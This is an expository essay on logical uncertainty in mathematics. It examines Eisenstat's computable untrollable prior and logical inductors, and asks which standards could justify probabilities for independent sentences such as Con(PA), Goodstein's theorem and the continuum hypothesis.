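In January 2018, Demski reported in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that Sam Eisenstat had found a computable prior that limits how far a troll can move its probabilities. Like Demski's 2012 process, it builds a list from randomly drawn sentences, but it checks for contradictions using only propositional logic. The sentences are drawn from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive weight.

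Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the sequence of theorems that the reasoner will learn. When the first proof arrives, the reasoner conditions on that theorem having been the first draw, and it does likewise for each later theorem. After n theorems, its belief in φ is the chance that φ will appear if the process starts from those n theorems and continues at random.

A program can calculate these beliefs to any desired accuracy, because it can check propositional consistency and estimate how many draws it will take for a sentence or its negation to come up. If φ and its negation each have weight 0.001, for example, the chance that neither comes up in 10,000 draws is about two in a billion.

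As long as the theorems so far don't settle φ by propositional logic, the next draw is φ with probability μ(φ) and its negation with probability μ(not φ). The probability of φ is therefore at least μ(φ) and at most 1 − μ(not φ).

To apply this prior to the digits of π, we give Con(PA) and its negation a weight of 0.1 each. "Odd" and "even" get 0.2 each for the first digit, 0.1 each for the second, 0.05 each for the third, and so on. We leave out all other sentences. After the theorem "if PA is consistent, then the first digit is odd" is proved, the probability of Con(PA) depends only on the order of Con(PA), its negation, and "odd" and "even" for the first digit. Con(PA) comes first among these four with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. "Odd" comes first with probability 1/3, and Con(PA) is then added with probability 1/2. If "even" or the negation of Con(PA) comes first, Con(PA) can't be added.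 Its probability is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The table compares this reasoner with one that treats the digits as fair coins, like the reasoner in the first example, but starts with Con(PA) at 0.50.

| Implications shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits as fair coins | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Eisenstat's prior | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The belief goes to 0 in the top row but can never fall below 0.1 in the bottom row, where each further digit matters less because its weight is smaller.

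Eisenstat's reasoner is close to what Mercier and colleagues wished for in 2026, because it is computable, starts by giving weight to lists of sentences that contradict PA, and learns logic as it goes.

### Why the beliefs converge

A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician* gave a tidier version of Demski's proof. Suppose φ is a sentence that the theorems never settle, and we want its probability to stop changing by more than ε.

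1. Choose a finite set of sentences, including φ, that carries nearly all the weight of μ. The weight left outside should be less than μ(φ) × ε/2.
2. The process is then very likely to draw φ before it draws anything outside the set. The chance that it doesn't is below ε/2, whatever theorems have arrived.
3. When the process draws φ, it either keeps φ or discards it because the list already implies "not φ". Either way, it has settled φ. So apart from an error below ε/2, the belief in φ depends only on which combinations of true and false the theorems allow for sentences in the set.
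4. There are finitely many combinations, and theorems can only rule them out. After some day no more combinations disappear, and from then on the belief moves by less than ε.

The order of the theorems does not affect the limit, since any order eventually rules out the same combinations. If the theorem prover eventually prints every theorem of PA, all of them have probability 1 in the limit, and the limit is a coherent distribution over PA.

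### How much protection the floor gives

The weights of μ add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For any ε above 0, only finitely many sentences have a floor above ε. One reader objected that the reasoner is therefore still trollable in a weaker sense, because a troll may be able to swing the belief in any of the other sentences between ε and 1 − ε. The reader found it especially unnatural to protect only a few members of a family of essentially similar sentences, such as the successive cases of an induction.

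Defenders replied that the beliefs are not arbitrary within these limits, because they converge and come from a probability distribution over propositionally consistent lists. Once the theorems have settled how the heavily weighted sentences relate to each other, a new theorem that links φ to an obscure sentence has almost no effect on the belief in φ. This is an advantage over the priors that Demski's theorem covers, since a troll can cause only finitely many large swings in the belief in any one sentence. But no program can compute, for each sentence, a day after which these swings are over. If one could, the limit would be a computable coherent distribution over PA, which is impossible. So the belief in a long sentence on any day may still depend on the order in which theorems arrived.

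The floor also limits how far honest evidence can lower a sentence's probability. Many researchers doubt that P = NP (that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), partly because many ways in which it could have been true have failed. In Eisenstat's prior, each failure removes one route by which "P = NP" might get onto the list, but the process can still draw the sentence itself, so its probability never falls below its weight. A high floor thus blocks fair evidence as well as the troll's, while a very low floor blocks little of either. Critics also point out that a set of axioms fixes its consequences in advance, whereas this reasoner treats each theorem as a fresh random draw.

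The reasoner doesn't learn which sorts of theorems tend to arrive, either. It always expects the next ones to come from μ, even after a long run with an obvious pattern. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a post from February 2018, tries to fix this by adding random programs that act as rules. Each program reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. The process removes a program that runs over time, rejects the theorems so far, or rejects both φ and its negation as the next sentence. When the remaining programs disagree about the next sentence, the process chooses at random in proportion to their weights and removes the programs that disagree with the choice. Updating on theorems should then favour rules that the theorems follow, such as "whatever this other program prints is true".

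The post presents most of these benefits as expectations, without proofs, and its approach has two problems. First, a fast substitute for full propositional logic can eventually forbid both φ and its negation, and the process must then drop it. The reasoner is therefore nearly certain in advance that a rule which has always held will one day lapse. Second, beliefs are computable only if φ or its negation is nearly sure to appear among the theorems within a known time, and a reasoner may have good reason to expect that neither will appear for an astronomically long time.

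### What the limit gives independent sentences

The theorem prover never outputs an independent sentence φ or its negation, yet Eisenstat's reasoner is always certain that it will eventually output one of them. The reasoner's belief in Con(PA) is the probability that the prover will output Con(PA) and not its negation, but a prover for PA outputs neither (assuming, as before, that PA's axioms are true).

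Once the list contains every theorem of PA, a new sentence contradicts the list by propositional logic exactly when PA and the other sentences drawn together refute it. The limit is therefore the 2012 prior with the same weights, started from the axioms of PA, and it depends on notation in the same way.

The arbitrary choices are easier to find in Eisenstat's reasoner than in a logical inductor. The designer knows lower and upper bounds on the probability of every independent sentence before the first theorem arrives, whereas the logical inductor's Occam bounds contain an unknown constant. The 2016 algorithm is also not guaranteed to reach the same limit for every order of theorems, because the timing of a theorem affects which traders still have money. The limit of Eisenstat's prior depends only on μ and the set of theorems.

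But μ can be almost anything. A designer who gives Con(PA) a weight of 0.9 gets a limit of at least 0.9 for it, and one who gives "PA is inconsistent" a weight of 0.9 gets a limit of at most 0.1 for Con(PA). Even if both condition on every theorem of PA, in any order, their limits differ by at least 0.8.

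## What could make beliefs about independent sentences reasonable

A designer can give Con(PA) almost any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing the weights of a logical inductor's traders, or of the sentences in Eisenstat's prior. Philosophers, logicians and set theorists have proposed several standards that might give us a reason to prefer, say, 0.99 to 0.02. We can test these standards on three sentences: Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem and the continuum hypothesis.

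Goodstein's theorem is that every sequence of the following kind reaches 0. To start one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2 and write the exponents in the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 gives 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and so on, and the sequence reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 100 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved the theorem in 1944 using infinite ordinal numbers. His proof can be carried out in ZFC, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the theorem. It is a Π2 sentence, and PA proves each of its instances, because a finite calculation confirms each one.

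The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as there are natural numbers or as many as there are real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute CH, as Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. CH is not a sentence of arithmetic, so the base theory here has to be ZFC. Adding CH or its negation to ZFC does not make any new arithmetical sentences provable.

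ZFC proves Con(PA) as well as Goodstein's theorem, so for those two the base theory is PA.

| Standard | Con(PA) | Goodstein's theorem | CH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | any value between 0 and 1 | any lower value | any value between 0 and 1 |
| Simplicity | depends on notation | depends on notation | depends on notation |
| Truth in the ordinary numbers | 1 | 1 | no answer |
| The same, for Π1 sentences only | 1 | no answer | no answer |
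| Trust in one's own axioms | accept | accept, if the trust is strong enough | no answer |
| Symmetry | depends on how we count alternatives | depends on how we count alternatives | depends on how we count alternatives |
| Set theorists' reasons | accept | accept | disputed |

### Coherence and simplicity

Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior need only be coherent to be reasonable. Bruno de Finetti, the view's best-known advocate, was concerned with empirical events, but one can apply it to sentences too. It then permits any probability for Con(PA) and for CH, but it requires a non-dogmatic reasoner to give Goodstein's theorem a lower probability than Con(PA), because PA proves that Goodstein's theorem implies Con(PA) but does not prove the converse.

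De Finetti explained probabilities as prices for bets that somebody eventually settles. A ticket that pays a dollar if PA is inconsistent could pay off some day. A ticket on Con(PA) never can, because nobody can finish searching every proof for a contradiction, and neither a ticket on CH nor one on its negation can pay off. Betting still supports coherence, since someone who sells a ticket on one sentence and pays more for a ticket on a stronger sentence loses money immediately. But nobody will ever lose money for giving an undecidable sentence a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing tickets in every world that the theorems have not excluded, which is a bookkeeping rule that involves no payment.

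Demski's 2012 prior extends Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses to sentences, but whether Con(PA) or "PA is inconsistent" counts as simpler depends on the notation. The same is true when Goodstein's theorem or CH is compared with its negation.

Simplicity is a better guide if we apply it to models. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA, however we number its elements. The ordinary numbers are therefore the only countable model whose arithmetic a program can carry out. This is a fair reason to put little weight on models in which some nonstandard number codes a "proof" of a contradiction. But a prior that puts all its weight on the one computable model is certain of every truth of arithmetic, so no program can converge to it. The test doesn't help with CH, because no model of ZFC has a membership relation that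 a program can compute.

### Truth in the ordinary numbers

Anyone who takes arithmetic to be about 0, 1, 2 and so on will think that a good probability for Con(PA) is close to the truth. Gaifman's condition leads to this standard, and by Tarski's theorem no program can meet it for every arithmetical sentence. We can still use it to call 0.02 a bad probability for Con(PA), just as we can call a weather forecast bad without being able to forecast perfectly.

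For CH, the counterpart of the ordinary numbers would be one intended universe of sets. Georg Kreisel pointed out in the 1960s that the axioms of set theory settle CH if we state them in second-order logic, where "all properties" has a fixed meaning. Nobody knows whether they imply CH or its negation.

A weaker standard requires certainty only about true Π1 sentences. No coherent, limit-computable prior meets it either. Even if a reasoner could meet it, that would not settle what they should believe about Goodstein's theorem, as the following argument shows.

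1. Suppose that PA and a true Π1 sentence π together proved Goodstein's theorem. We need only consider one such sentence, since a proof uses finitely many and we can join them with "and".
2. PA alone would then prove that, for every starting number, a search will find either the step at which the sequence reaches 0 or a counterexample to π.
3. Since π is true, the search never finds a counterexample. It is therefore a program that finds the end of every Goodstein sequence, and PA proves that it always halts.
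4. But the lengths of Goodstein sequences grow faster than the output of any program that PA proves to halt on every input, so there is no such program.

It is therefore coherent to be certain of every true Π1 sentence and to give Goodstein's theorem a probability of 0.

### Trust in one's own axioms

Solomon Feferman built on Alan Turing's 1939 work to study which further principles a person takes on by accepting a theory. On this view, anyone who accepts PA should also accept Con(PA), even though PA doesn't prove it.

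Unlike coherence, this standard treats Con(PA) and its negation differently. Let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, and a coherent reasoner may accept it. But T proves that T is inconsistent, because any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in T. Nobody can consistently accept T and add the claim that T is consistent. Someone who accepts PA can add Con(PA), and then Con(PA + Con(PA)), without this conflict. Of the standards so far that a program could follow, only this one gives a reason to side with Con(PA).

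A designer can condition a logical inductor on Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this also works for infinite lists of sentences. If a program can write the list quickly, and we condition the prices of day n on its first n sentences, we get a logical inductor over the base theory plus the whole list. A designer could therefore start from an inductor without axioms and condition it on PA, or condition on the whole chain of consistency statements that starts with Con(PA). In the second case, the new inductor would assign each statement in the chain probability 1 in the limit, but would not settle whether the theory that contains them all is consistent.

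Turing proved that for any true Π1 sentence, we can describe a stage just beyond all the finite ones at which the theory proves that sentence. This doesn't let us reach all the true Π1 sentences by trust alone, because the description of the stage is a program that lists the earlier theories, and Turing builds the program so that it works properly only if the sentence is true. Someone who doesn't already know that the sentence is true has no reason to trust the stage.

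Consistency statements are Π1 sentences, so by the argument about Goodstein sequences, PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem however many of them we add. We can prove it if we trust PA more strongly and add, for each property φ, the axiom "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". PA can prove that it proves every instance of Goodstein's theorem, so the new axiom gives the theorem itself. The axiom for the property "n does not code a proof of a contradiction" also gives Con(PA). Trusting ZFC in this way would not help decide CH, because whether ZFC proves a sentence is an arithmetical question, and no arithmetical sentence decides CH.

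One objection is that a person may use PA as a tool without believing that it is true, and so without committing to anything further. It also doesn't follow that a logical inductor contradicts itself by doubting Con(PA). The inductor becomes certain of each theorem of PA, but "all theorems of PA are true" is not a sentence of arithmetic, so the inductor assigns it no probability. The standard also does not settle how fast trust should decline along the chain. Someone who gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.99 may have good reason to give Con(PA + Con(PA)) 0.98, or 0.9.

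### What an inductor expects of its final beliefs

A doubt about Con(PA) can spread indirectly to sentences that PA decides. Logical inductors trust their future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of sentences that a program can write quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the price the inductor expects it to have on a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asks whether an inductor over PA can trust its limit beliefs in the same way. This would require the inductor to expect a sentence's limit price to be about equal to its current price, and PA to prove that the limit exists.

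The inductor in the 2016 paper fails at the start because PA cannot prove that the inductor's prices converge. The convergence proof assumes that the base theory is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, the theorem prover would eventually output a contradiction, no world would be consistent with that output, and the criterion would no longer restrict the prices.

Garrabrant fixes this by adding a rule that sets all prices to 0 permanently if the theorem prover ever outputs a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, the rule never changes a price. But PA can now prove that the prices converge, because they converge by the original proof if PA is consistent and converge to 0 if it is inconsistent.

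The inductor still does not trust its limit. Suppose the limit price of Con(PA) is 0.70. The price of "1 = 1" approaches 1. The inductor's final price for "1 = 1" is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, so its estimate of that final price approaches 0.70. It is practically certain that 1 = 1 but expects to end up only 70 per cent confident of it. If a designer sets the probability of Con(PA) to 0.10, the estimate approaches 0.10.

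A commenter on the post tried two other rules for what to do after a contradiction. Under the first, the theorem prover continues with the alphabetically first sentence that is consistent with what it had printed before the contradiction. PA can then prove that the prices form a logical inductor over some consistent theory, though not that this theory is PA. The commenter offered a proof that this inductor trusts its limit, but later marked a step as false and wrote that the construction appeared to be broken. The second rule freezes the prices on the day of the contradiction, so if PA is inconsistent, the limit is the price on some future day. The theorem about trust in future prices does not apply, because it covers only days that a program can compute, and PA cannot show that the day of the contradiction is one of them.

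These attempts leave the question open. The example with "1 = 1" does show that trust in limit beliefs can depend on trust in the axioms, so someone who wants an inductor to reason about its own limit beliefs has a practical reason to care about its probability for Con(PA).

### Symmetry

Pure inductive logic, a branch of mathematical logic that goes back to Carnap, looks for reasonable priors by appeal to symmetry. Its modern form is mainly the work of Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská. In *New Rationality Principles in Pure Inductive Logic*, Howarth (2015) describes an agent in a world where the names a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on cover everything that exists. The agent has no idea what the names and predicates mean, so it has no reason to treat one name differently from another. By the principle of constant exchangeability, it must give "a₁ is white and a₂ is not" the same probability as "a₂ is white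 and a₁ is not".

The names of numbers are not interchangeable in this way. "0 is less than 1" is a theorem of PA, but swapping the names gives "1 is less than 0", which PA refutes. In pure inductive logic, an agent that starts with interchangeable names also cannot learn arithmetic afterwards by conditioning. Suppose that different names stand for different objects, and take the hypothesis that exactly one object is the number zero. By symmetry, each name has the same probability of being the name of zero. These possibilities are exclusive and there are infinitely many of them, so each must have probability 0, or their sum would exceed 1. Pure inductive logic includes the Gaifman condition in its definition of a probability, so the hypothesis also has probability 0 and the agent can never learn it.

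A stronger principle, spectrum exchangeability, has a similar effect without any assumption about different names. A complete description of finitely many objects sorts them into groups whose members it does not distinguish, and under this principle its probability depends only on the sizes of the groups. Howarth proves that the sentences to which every such prior gives probability 1 are exactly those that are true in all finite structures. Suppose that nothing bears a relation R to itself, everything bears R to something, and R holds from a to c whenever it holds from a to b and from b to c. "Less than" among the natural numbers is such a relation. No finite structure contains one, because following R from object to object would eventually lead back to an earlier object, which would then bear R to itself. So every prior of this kind gives probability 0 to R having these properties, and it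 cannot be conditioned on these basic facts about the order of the numbers. Howarth concludes more generally that spectrum exchangeability conflicts with giving every consistent sentence a positive probability.

We could instead look for symmetry among the sentences that PA leaves open. If we know nothing that favours Con(PA) over its negation, perhaps each should get 1/2. But then Con(PA + Con(PA)) should also get 1/2, which gives "PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not" probability 0, although PA doesn't refute it. If we treat the three possible combinations alike, Con(PA) gets 2/3. If we extend the chain to nine statements, each saying that PA plus the previous statement is consistent, Con(PA) holds in nine of the ten possible combinations and gets 0.9. We could also pick sentences that PA + "PA is inconsistent" leaves open, count those combinations separately, and push the probability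 of Con(PA) towards 0.

CH has the same problem. Call the infinite sizes above that of the natural numbers the first, the second, and so on. Under CH, the set of real numbers has the first size, but ZFC is also compatible with its having the second, the third, or many others. Assigning equal probability to CH and its negation gives CH probability 1/2, while assigning equal probability to the first ten sizes gives it 1/10.

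### Reasons for new axioms

Mathematicians argue about which unproved sentences to accept, and Penelope Maddy collected many of their arguments in *Believing the Axioms*, a two-part article from 1988. Some start from the idea of a set, such as the argument that the universe of sets should be as rich as possible. Others are based on an axiom's consequences. Gödel wrote in 1947 that an axiom might deserve acceptance, like a theory in physics, because it had many verifiable consequences and shed light on a whole field.

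These reasons support Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem about as well as any reasons could, since both follow from ZFC, which mathematicians have used for a century without finding a contradiction. They conflict on CH. Gödel's axiom V = L, which limits the universe to sets we can build in stages by definitions, implies CH, but many set theorists reject the axiom because they think it makes the universe too small. Other axioms are meant to make the universe richer, and one of these, Martin's Maximum, implies that CH is false. The axioms with the widest support beyond ZFC assert that extremely large infinite sets exist, and Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the usual axioms of this type do not decide CH.

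A logical inductor need not pick up such reasons without help. Suppose an axiom A has a price of 0.30 and implies a sentence C, which has a price of 0.50 and which PA can decide but has not yet decided. If PA proves C, Bayes' rule would raise A to 0.60, much as Gödel proposed. But logical inductors need not follow Bayes' rule when a theorem arrives, and the criterion does not require the increase to last. In the limit, C has probability 1 whether or not A is true, so it is no longer evidence for A. As long as PA leaves A open, a designer can fix A's limit price at any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and no number of verified consequences will move it.

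Pluralists reject the search for the right value. Joel David Hamkins argued in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012) that there are many universes of sets, that CH is true in some and false in others, and that our detailed knowledge of how to move between them answers the question of whether CH is true. On this view, asking for the probability of CH makes no more sense than asking for the probability of Euclid's parallel postulate, which holds in some geometries and fails in others.

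A coherent distribution partly suits a pluralist, since it spreads its weight over many completions instead of picking one. But the pluralist has no use for the particular weights, because if CH holds in some universes and fails in others, a probability of 0.7 for CH does not express a degree of confidence in anything.

Logicians disagree about how much of arithmetic this affects. Hamkins proposed that the natural numbers of every universe look nonstandard from some other universe. If so, there is no privileged set of ordinary numbers, and it is not a mistake for an inductor to keep some weight on nonstandard ones. Feferman doubted that CH is a definite question but did not doubt that arithmetical sentences are true or false. His view seems more plausible for Con(PA), because anyone who understands what a proof is seems to understand what it would take for a proof of a contradiction to exist.

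### Why calibration supplies no standard

We usually judge forecasters by their records. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which someone forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, the forecasts are calibrated. The calibration theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues cover only sentences that the base theory decides, where a sentence scores 1 if the theory proves it and 0 otherwise.

If we applied the same score to an independent sentence, both it and its negation would get 0. A reasoner who matched these scores would give both a probability of 0, but coherence requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. So extending calibration against provability to independent sentences would violate coherence.

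A reasoner never gets feedback on an independent sentence, and even for sentences that PA decides, the feedback has to come in time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether one very late digit of π is even. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits does well to give every sentence a probability of 0.5, but the clusters grow so fast that these probabilities look badly calibrated most of the time. They can guarantee unbiased probabilities on such a list only for sentences far enough apart that the reasoner learns how one turned out before it assigns a probability to the next.

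Proofs give a little feedback about consistency, but only in one direction. Suppose a reasoner estimates that 5 per cent of a long list of axiom systems, each at least as strong as PA, are inconsistent. If a search finds contradictions in 8 per cent of them, the estimate was too low. But nothing PA proves can show that the estimate was too high, because PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove that any of these systems is consistent. The reasoner can learn which systems yield contradictions early and how the rate of new contradictions falls as the search gets longer. Someone who wants a probability for Con(PA) could reasonably extrapolate from this record, but no proof in PA will confirm the extrapolation.

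We could also bring in a judge who knows more. Every independent Π1 sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, so this judge would find a probability of 0.70 for all of them far too low. The inductor can't act on this, because it can't tell which Π1 sentences are independent. A judge who used ZFC could at least announce some results, including that Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem are true. But a judge who used PA + "PA is inconsistent", which is also consistent, would announce the opposite about Con(PA). We therefore need one of the other standards to choose the judge.

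### Whether the gap matters

A good reason not to worry about any of this is that in practice we only meet finite instances of a general claim, and inductors predict those well. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can quickly write down a list of programs that all halt, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth program halts" approaches 1, however long the programs run. So an inductor over PA learns to expect, by day n, that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0, even though the sequence starting from 4 is already too long for anyone to compute step by step.

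These theorems also cover programs that never halt, even if PA cannot prove that they run forever. For every computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. A search for a contradiction in PA is one such program, and an inductor satisfies these theorems whatever its limit price for Con(PA). The commenter on *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* sketches a proof that, in the long run, conditioning on Con(PA) does not change the prices an inductor expects to have on any later day that a program can compute. If this is right, the doubt about Con(PA) is irrelevant to every forecast with a date. The case is even clearer for CH, which has no finite instances to get wrong.

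Suppose a reasoner gives "PA is inconsistent" a probability of 0.90 and will lose a dollar on the day that someone finds a contradiction. It is also nearly certain that nobody will find one in the next 1,000 days. If it discounts future losses by 1 per cent per day, a dollar lost after 1,000 days matters as much as 0.004 cents lost today. The reasoner would therefore pay almost nothing for insurance, and so would one that gives "PA is inconsistent" a probability of 0.01. But a reasoner with the same beliefs that cares equally about losses on all days would pay up to 90 cents, even though it predicts that no contradiction will be found before any date it can compute.

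So for decisions with a time horizon, the gap matters little once the inductor has learned enough. But the theorems give no useful bound on how long that takes. They also give no guarantee about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day, such as "no proof of a contradiction in PA has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" on day 1,000. An inductor that assigns a high probability to PA being inconsistent may still give that sentence a low price then, and a user may have to act before the price improves.

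General claims also matter for their own sake. An inductor can be confident that a program halts on each input in turn without being confident that it halts on every input. A programmer can reasonably ignore this difference, since the program will only ever run on finitely many inputs, but it matters to a mathematician deciding whether to adopt an axiom, because axioms are general claims and their value lies in what they imply for every case.

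The gap also affects how a reasoner understands its own methods. Mercier and colleagues list a reason a practical scientist might insist on a fixed sequence of objects, which is that it is unclear how to reason about the long-run behaviour of a statistical procedure without a definition of limits that relies on such a sequence. A logical inductor's guarantees are claims about the long run, and the inductor is uncertain what the long run contains. It correctly predicts its own price for "1 = 1" on any day that a program can compute. But under the rule that lets PA prove convergence, its estimate of that price's limit is whatever probability its designer gave to Con(PA).
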